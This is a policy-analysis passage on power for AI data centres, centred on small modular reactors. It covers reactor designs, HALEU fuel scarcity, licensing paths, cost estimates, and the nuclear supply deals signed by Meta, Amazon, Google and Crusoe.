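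The evidence on the other side is mostly regional. In October 2026, unseasonable heat and plant closures for maintenance left PJM so short of power that the Energy Department issued an emergency order allowing the grid operator to call on backup generators. The department estimates that more than 35 gigawatts of such generators stand unused across the country, so part of the shortage comes from rules and air permits. A builder that can choose its region, accept interruptions or burn gas on site can probably get power sooner than memory chips, but one that needs a gigawatt of firm supply in northern Virginia probably can't.

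Some smaller companies also have access to power. TeraWulf already had a site with electricity for mining bitcoin when AI companies began looking for sites. CoreWeave also began in cryptocurrency mining. An existing grid connection can be a bigger advantage than having more money, though the owner often ends up renting to a large company.

A site just under FERC's suggested 50-megawatt threshold would avoid most of the new procedures. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio, it could run about 45,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times as many as the Lux supercomputer. That is plenty for a university or a company serving its own customers, but too few for a frontier developer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 145 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. A newcomer training at that scale has to seek the same power lines, turbines and long contracts as Google and Meta, with weaker credit.

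How much longer newcomers wait is unknown. PJM's new register records each large customer's location, power supply and planned growth. If PJM added application dates and published waiting times by customer size, outsiders could see whether a startup requesting 100 megawatts waits longer than a hyperscaler requesting the same amount in the same place.

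## Small modular reactors: timing, cost and reserved output

The largest technology companies have already contracted for much of the output of America's existing reactors, so anyone else who wants nuclear power for AI will mostly have to wait for new plants. Many of the planned plants are small modular reactors. Udinmwen (2026) noted in November, in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*, that no small modular reactor operates commercially in the United States yet.

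If developers meet every date they have announced, they will have about 4.5 gigawatts of reactors in service by 2035 under their deals with technology companies. That is 15% of the 2024–2030 growth in data-centre demand that the grid operator PJM forecast for its region. Meta has reserved or holds rights to 4 of the 4.5 gigawatts.

### Four ways to cool a reactor

Every reactor needs a coolant to carry heat from its fuel to the equipment that makes electricity. The coolant determines how strong the vessel must be, how hot the plant can run and often which fuel it needs.

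| Coolant | Examples | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, NuScale | Decades of experience, ordinary fuel | High pressure requires thick steel vessels |
| Liquid sodium | Oklo's Aurora, TerraPower's Natrium, Aalo's reactors | Runs near atmospheric pressure | Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water |
| Helium gas | X-energy's Xe-100, Radiant's Kaleidos | Very hot output, useful to factories | Special fuel that few plants make |
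| Molten salt | Kairos Power's reactors | Hot, at low pressure | Salt can corrode metal, little operating experience |

Natrium produces 345 megawatts, slightly more than the usual limit for a small reactor. Its molten salt tank stores heat so the plant can deliver 500 megawatts when demand peaks, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Meta strikes deals with Vistra, Oklo, TerraPower*. Because the tank adds no energy overall, it is worth more to a grid with evening peaks than to a data centre that runs at full power all day.

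The Xe-100, the most unusual of the leading designs, circulates more than 200,000 graphite pebbles through its core, each holding about 18,000 coated particles of uranium, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). X-energy relies on those coatings to hold in radioactive material. According to the Czech article *AI má obrovský hlad po elektřině. Řešením mají být malé jaderné reaktory* (volny.centrum.cz, 2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the plant lacks a conventional containment structure and depends too heavily on its fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to allow construction under set conditions. If later tests supported Lyman and X-energy had to add a containment structure, the design would lose part of its cost advantage.

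### Who makes the fuel

Today's large reactors burn uranium enriched to less than 5%. Aurora, Natrium, the Xe-100 and the Kairos design need HALEU, which is enriched to 5–20%. Russia used to be the only commercial supplier, but Congress banned imports of Russian uranium in 2024, with waivers possible until the end of 2027. The main American producer, Centrus, has been making about 900 kilograms a year under an Energy Department contract at Piketon, Ohio, beside the Portsmouth site.

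That is very little. For its first Aurora, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oklo will use about five tonnes of fuel that the government recovered from an old research reactor. Centrus would need five and a half years at its present rate to make as much. Oklo's planned campus in Ohio could have sixteen reactors, and if each also took five tonnes to start, they would need

16 × 5 tonnes ÷ 0.9 tonnes a year ≈ 89 years

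of that output. So the Ohio project depends on enrichment plants that companies have yet to build. In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $900 million each to Centrus and to General Matter, a startup with a site at Paducah, to build HALEU capacity.

Oklo has also proposed using the government's surplus plutonium as fuel until enough HALEU is available. Its managers equate 20 tonnes of plutonium with 160 to 200 tonnes of HALEU, according to StatementDog's *Oklo Inc. (OKLO) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). This would be enough to start 32 to 40 Aurora reactors. But plutonium can be used in weapons, so the fuel would need much tighter security, and only the government can release it.

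Enriched uranium must also be made into fuel before a reactor can use it. X-energy's first plant at Oak Ridge, TX-1, will be able to supply eleven Xe-100 reactors. The company's customers plan many more: four for the chemical company Dow in Texas, up to twelve for Energy Northwest in Washington State and twelve for Centrica in Britain. X-energy plans to build more fuel plants but has not said which one would supply the Washington project.

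Some developers have avoided the problem. Last Energy uses conventional fuel in a water-cooled design. Aalo has signed a supply deal with the European enrichment company Urenco, according to *Introducing our SMR power rankings* (2026), an enthusiastic newsletter about nuclear startups from Rational Optimist Society.

The Energy Department wants several states to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses, which could combine enrichment, fuel fabrication, recycling, waste handling and power generation. On 3 December 2026 it chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to start drafting host agreements (Patel, 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). Oklo's managers have pointed out that any money from the federal Nuclear Waste Fund would depend on Congress. No agreements have been signed yet, so the campuses are unlikely to produce fuel for the first reactors, but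 the host states can still negotiate over who gets the fuel and power.

### Two routes to permission

A reactor that sells power commercially needs the NRC's approval. Under the older and still common procedure, the developer first gets a construction permit and later a separate operating licence. On 9 November, the NRC issued its third advanced-reactor construction permit of 2026, for Dow's Long Mott project, which consists of four Xe-100 reactors at Seadrift, Texas. Dow applied in March 2025. The NRC counts the review as 18 months, presumably from the date it accepted the application.

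For Long Mott, the NRC started with a shorter environmental assessment, found no significant impact and finished in under 12 months, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Clears Long Mott’s Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. A full environmental impact statement for a nuclear plant has usually taken three to six years. X-energy expects later projects to benefit from the Long Mott review, including the one Amazon is funding in Washington State.

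Dow has a construction permit for its Texas nuclear project but has not yet decided to build. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and a final one after that, with start-up in the early 2030s, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. It must also obtain an operating licence before loading fuel, so a faster review shortens only one of several steps. Young (2026), in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, notes that costs remain high and some projects are still in trouble.

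The Energy Department can authorise test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. Developers agree on a safety design with the department, submit a preliminary safety analysis and then a final one, pass a readiness review and get approval to load fuel. At Idaho National Laboratory some developers plan to start under the department's authority and move to an NRC licence for commercial operation, according to NRIC's *Day 2 AM Presentations* (2026). (NRIC is the national reactor innovation centre at the laboratory.)

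Test sites are another scarce input that the government controls. Radiant got the first turn in DOME, a containment building that Idaho National Laboratory has converted for testing small reactors, and other developers have to wait or find their own site. The laboratory's research can also help private companies. Aalo based its design on MARVEL, a small sodium-cooled reactor that the laboratory expected to start in December 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Microreactors Rack Up Wins With Grid-Scale Plants Stuck At Planning Meetings* (2026).

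The NRC rejected Oklo's licence application for a 1.5-megawatt Aurora reactor in 2022, and the planned size has since grown to 75 megawatts. Oklo is first seeking approval for its Idaho reactor from the Energy Department. The department has approved the preliminary safety analysis, but Oklo does not expect to submit the final one before 2028. Oklo also hopes to use Part 57, a simpler NRC procedure for small reactors, which it expected to be available by the end of 2026.

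### What first criticality proves

Each fission in a reactor releases neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. Engineers use k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 1, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical, which can happen at almost zero power.

The four test reactors that met Trump's July 2026 goal all reached criticality within a month of each other: Antares on 4 June 2026, Valar Atomics on 18 June, Deployable Energy on 30 June and Aalo on 4 July. Aalo had broken ground only eight months earlier. Its test reactor has a full-size core, so its engineers can learn a good deal from the result about the fuel, control rods and instruments. But it has no sodium flowing through it and cannot make electricity.

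Aalo will test the sodium system separately, in a prototype that circulates 60,000 pounds of sodium and contains no nuclear fuel. It then has to combine the two in a 10-megawatt plant. The commercial version, the Aalo Pod, would connect five such reactors to one turbine and produce 50 megawatts. The Pod needs NRC approval.

The dates for these steps do not agree. POWER Magazine's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) describes a company plan to build and license the 10-megawatt plant in 2027 and hold demonstrations in 2028. In the same article, Aalo's chief executive, Matt Loszak, expects to finish a reactor by the end of 2026 and generate electricity in 2027. Aalo's list of tests includes a 100-hour run at full power. A data centre needs power for 8,760 hours a year, so even a successful run would leave most questions about reliability open.

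China has already gone through these stages with a reactor of the same general type as the Xe-100. Construction of the pebble-bed plant at Shidao Bay began in December 2012. The plant reached criticality in September 2021, sent its first power to the grid that December and entered commercial operation in December 2023, 27 months after criticality and 11 years after construction began. Later units should be quicker, but an American developer whose reactor has only just reached criticality has no strong reason to expect steady commercial power within a year.

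### Canada and China

China's second project, Linglong One on the island of Hainan, uses ordinary water cooling and produces 125 megawatts. Construction began in July 2021, and the state company that owns it planned to start commercial operation in the first half of 2026. The familiar coolant and conventional fuel probably explain much of why its schedule was shorter than Shidao Bay's. If American developers could match that five-year schedule, plants they started in 2027 would open in 2032.

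Canada's leading project is also water-cooled. In May 2025 Ontario approved four BWRX-300 reactors at Darlington, the first of which is due to supply power by the end of 2030. Provincially owned Ontario Power Generation is building them for the public grid. A data centre in Ontario can buy some of that power as an ordinary customer, but no technology company has first claim on it. Ontario's electricity customers and taxpayers carry most of the risk that Meta and Amazon have taken on in their American deals.

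Darlington also has the most useful published budget, because it covers several identical units. Ontario expects the four units to cost C$20.9 billion in total. The first accounts for C$6.1 billion and shared facilities for another C$1.6 billion, which leaves about C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28% less than the first.

### Why small might be cheaper, and why the first units are not

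Large reactors became standard because equipment does not cost twice as much when it is twice as big. A common rule in engineering is that cost rises with size to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a 75-megawatt reactor would cost

(1,100 ÷ 75)^0.4 ≈ 2.9

times as much per kilowatt as a 1,100-megawatt one. Developers of small reactors hope to make up the difference with simpler designs and factory production. Workers who make the same part repeatedly get faster, suppliers invest in better tools, and less of the work takes place outdoors on a crowded site.

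Economists usually describe the savings from repetition as a fixed percentage cut in unit cost each time the number of units doubles. Ontario's budget implies a cut of about 20%. At that rate, a manufacturer would overcome a 2.9-fold cost disadvantage after about 28 units. At 10%, it would take around 1,200. The economic case for very small reactors is therefore sensitive to a rate that nobody can yet measure. Costs can also rise with repetition, as they often did for US builders of large reactors in the 1970s and 1980s.

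The cost of the first unit also includes design changes, qualifying each new supplier for nuclear work, and interest that accumulates during delays. Oklo built its Groves-1 test reactor for about $65 million, plus $10 million for fuel, according to AlphaSense's *Oklo Inc Earnings* (2026). A low-power test reactor needs no turbine and very little cooling, so this low figure is almost no help in estimating the cost of a power plant.

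Factory production also doesn't reduce the number of people needed to run the plant. Oklo's *Aurora powerhouse project in Pike County, Ohio* (2026) lists 35 permanent jobs for each Aurora and 40 to 50 more for every eight units. Sixteen units would employ about 650 people, or 0.54 per megawatt. Perry, one of the existing Ohio reactors under contract to Meta, has a little over 600 employees for 1,268 megawatts, or about 0.48 per megawatt. The brochure presents the jobs as a benefit to the county, which they are, but the wages add to the price of power.

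### What the power might cost

Aalo's long-term target is 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $30 per megawatt-hour. Darlington suggests how ambitious that is. Its budget comes to about US$12,500 per kilowatt. If the owner has to earn 7.5% of the cost each year, which is roughly a 40-year loan at 7% interest, and the plant runs 93% of the time, then construction alone adds

$12,500 × 0.075 ÷ 8.15 megawatt-hours ≈ $115 per megawatt-hour.

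At 5% interest the figure falls to about $89, not including fuel and staff. For Aalo to sell at $30, its plants would have to cost less than about $3,300 per kilowatt even if fuel and staff were free. The investment bank Lazard, in its June 2025 survey, put power from new American nuclear plants at $141 to $220 per megawatt-hour without subsidies and from large gas plants at $48 to $109. Its nuclear range reflects the expensive Vogtle reactors in Georgia, which are large, so it shows the risk of high costs in first projects more than the likely cost of small reactors.

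Early cost estimates for small modular reactors can rise sharply, as they did for one American project. A Utah-based group of municipal utilities planned to buy power from six NuScale reactors, totalling 462 megawatts, at Idaho National Laboratory. In January 2023 the estimated construction cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. The target power price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal tax credits lowered the new price by about $30. Towns had signed up for only about a quarter of the output, and the partners cancelled the project that November.

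An AI company could have afforded it, since paying $120 per megawatt-hour instead of $50 would add about $0.6 billion a year to the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, or 5% to 6% of the yearly capital cost at Paducah. This is the main reason technology companies can sponsor first reactors when small towns can't. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities eye small modular nuclear reactors for reliability as hyperscalers drive demand*, lists technology companies and defence customers as the earliest adopters, while utilities are still concerned about siting and how to recover their costs.

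A data center builder's best reason to pay a high price for power is to get it sooner, and a new reactor takes longer than almost any alternative. Gas is likely to supply most large sites first, as in the plan for Savannah River, with reactors added later if they turn out well. *Trying to Get Away From Gas Turbines, Data Centers Place Their Hopes* (Castilho, 2026) reports that some experts wonder whether small reactors are mostly benefiting from a publicity push. The question is fair for any deal that commits the buyer to very little, but it is too dismissive of companies that have started building.

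### What the technology companies have signed

A company can take part in a reactor project in several ways. A binding purchase obliges it to pay for the power the plant delivers. An option lets it buy power without obliging it to. A prepayment gives the developer cash now in return for power later. An equity investment gives the company a share of the developer but no electricity.

| Buyer and developer | Planned size | What the buyer has | Status | Target dates |
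|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Oklo, Ohio | Up to 1.2 GW | Binding prepayment and capacity reservation, no commitment to build | 900 MW in PJM's grid study | First phase about 2030, all by 2034 |
| Meta and TerraPower | Up to 2.8 GW | Development funding for two units, option on six | No site chosen as of January 2026 | First unit 2032, all by 2035 |
| Amazon and X-energy, Washington State | 0.32 GW, up to 0.96 GW | Equity, development funding, option on the first 0.32 GW | No NRC application yet | None announced |
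| Google and Kairos | 0.5 GW | Purchase commitment | Non-nuclear part of test reactor at Oak Ridge complete by January 2026 | First unit about 2030, all by 2035 |
| Crusoe and Aalo, Idaho | 10 MW | Demonstration partnership | Site work began in mid-2026 | 2027 |

**Meta and Oklo.** The money will go mostly to fuel and early work on the site. American Nuclear Society's *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026) works out the number of reactors from the size of the Idaho unit:

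1,200 megawatts ÷ 75 megawatts = 16 units.

Oklo would have to bring a reactor into service about every four months to finish all sixteen between the start of 2030 and the end of 2034. Its first Aurora, in Idaho, is now due in 2028 or 2029, which leaves a year or two at most to learn from it. PJM's study covers 900 megawatts, or twelve of the sixteen reactors.

Oklo's campus would be in Pike County, near OpenAI's planned data centre at Portsmouth. Oklo would need 123 Aurora reactors to match the 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation planned there. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing to power, the full-size campus could run about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, well below what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

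Money is another constraint. Oklo held $3.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026. The Ohio campus would cost around $15 billion at Darlington's cost per kilowatt. This is a reasonable guide because the Darlington reactors have the same total output, though Oklo expects its design to be cheaper.

The government has little leverage over the project. Oklo now owns the 206 acres, formerly Energy Department land, which it bought with help from a local non-profit group that redevelops the site. The department therefore has no lease through which it could ask for a share of the power, which will go into the PJM grid.

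**Meta and TerraPower.** In March 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower a construction permit for its first Natrium reactor, at Kemmerer in Wyoming. TerraPower expects to complete it in 2030. Meta will pay for early development of the next two reactors and has rights to the energy from six more.

Amazon and X-energy aim for 5 gigawatts of Xe-100 capacity by 2039, which would take 63 reactors. But Amazon has the right to buy power from only the first four reactors of the Washington plant, at an undisclosed price. Energy Northwest, a public power agency, would run the plant. Amazon is also funding a second Xe-100 project with the utility AEP. According to Voltgrid News, X-energy warns investors that a single change in Amazon's priorities could affect both projects.

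**Google and Kairos.** Breakthrough Journal's *The New Nuclear Story* (2026) describes Google's approach as more hands-off, because Google has promised to buy electricity and leaves construction to Kairos. Of the five, this is the closest to an ordinary power contract. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has agreed to buy up to 50 megawatts from the first plant, and Google will receive the credit for carbon-free power. The electricity goes to the public grid, while Google helps to pay for the reactor.

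Crusoe, a cloud company much smaller than the hyperscalers, and Aalo plan to pair a reactor with AI computing at Idaho National Laboratory in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*). Ten megawatts would run about 9,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less computing power than the Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge. If the project works, it may be the first data centre with its own small reactor.

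Adding Amazon's 5-gigawatt goal to the full size of the other deals gives about 9.5 gigawatts. If all of it is built by 2039, it will roughly equal the gas generation planned for a single campus in Ohio.

### Do early buyers lock others out?

The main argument that they do is that Meta is ahead of other buyers in the queue. It has rights to the first sixteen Aurora reactors in Ohio and to the eight Natrium reactors that follow the Wyoming plant, and its prepayment will help Oklo secure fuel while HALEU is scarce. Oklo has also made a small investment in US Forged Rings, which makes large forged parts, in return for reserved capacity. A university, town or startup that wanted a reactor from either developer before 2035 would probably have to find one that Meta had given up.

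Options make this worse in one respect, because their holders can keep other customers waiting at little cost, while a company that has agreed to buy power must pay for it. Meta could decide in 2033 that gas and solar were cheaper and drop its six optional Natriums, and TerraPower might by then have lost other customers who could not wait. How serious this is depends on unpublished terms, especially whether Meta's rights expire if it does not confirm an order by a certain date.

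However, the first buyers pay for mistakes that later ones can avoid. If costs fell 20% with each doubling of units built, as Ontario's budget implies, the first sixteen Auroras would cost on average 39% more than the seventeenth. When Meta asked for proposals in 2024, it said it wanted enough units to achieve "material cost reductions", according to POWER. Much of the benefit would go to whoever ordered next, including Meta's competitors.

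Meta's option on six more units partly protects it. If Kemmerer is the first Natrium and Meta's two units are the second and third, then at the same rate of saving the six optional units would cost about a quarter less per unit than those two. The option lets Meta benefit from its own spending and from the public money that went into Kemmerer through a federal demonstration programme. If the savings are small, Meta can decline the other six.

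Whether later buyers pay less also depends on competition between developers. A company with the only working small reactor could keep the savings as profit, but it would have to pass some of them on if rivals also had working designs. Meta, Amazon and Google have made that competition more likely by funding four developers, although X-energy's dependence on Amazon shows how easily one of the four could drop out.

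Small reactors could eventually help smaller buyers. Only a very large company can contract for the output of a gigawatt reactor, but one 50-megawatt Aalo Pod could serve about 45,000 H100-equivalents. At $100 per megawatt-hour, 20 years of its output would cost about $800 million, compared with the roughly $12.5 billion that Google may pay for its 890 megawatts of nuclear upgrades. Most startups could not come close to affording that, but a mid-sized cloud company with steady customers might. The operator could also refuel the Pod's five reactors one at a time while the others keep running, which is impossible at a site with a single reactor.

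Factories would first have to make far more of these reactors. Radiant plans to build 50 portable reactors a year at Oak Ridge, but each produces only about 1.2 megawatts, so a year's production would supply less power than one Aurora. Aalo is moving into a million-square-foot factory, according to Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says*, but it has not yet generated any electricity for sale.

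The reservations will probably matter little to AI developers before the mid-2030s. A startup that cannot get an Aurora reactor in 2031 would most likely have used the grid or gas anyway. Industrial companies that need heat, and utilities that want to replace old plants, have more to lose from a long queue. If costs fall quickly, the important advantage will be a place in the production schedule after 2035. Meta and Amazon could already be entitled to one, while other companies would have to negotiate.

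The Energy Department can influence who gets that place because it distributes scarce HALEU fuel. It allotted some to TerraPower in 2025, and that May Trump ordered it to keep a reserve of at least 20 tonnes for private projects. Each Aurora needs five tonnes to start, so 20 tonnes would start four. The department could favor projects that leave part of their output open to other buyers, or take fuel back from a project whose customer has not committed to buy its output. It has no such control over fuel that developers buy from Centrus or General Matter on the open market, so its influence will weaken as commercial production grows.
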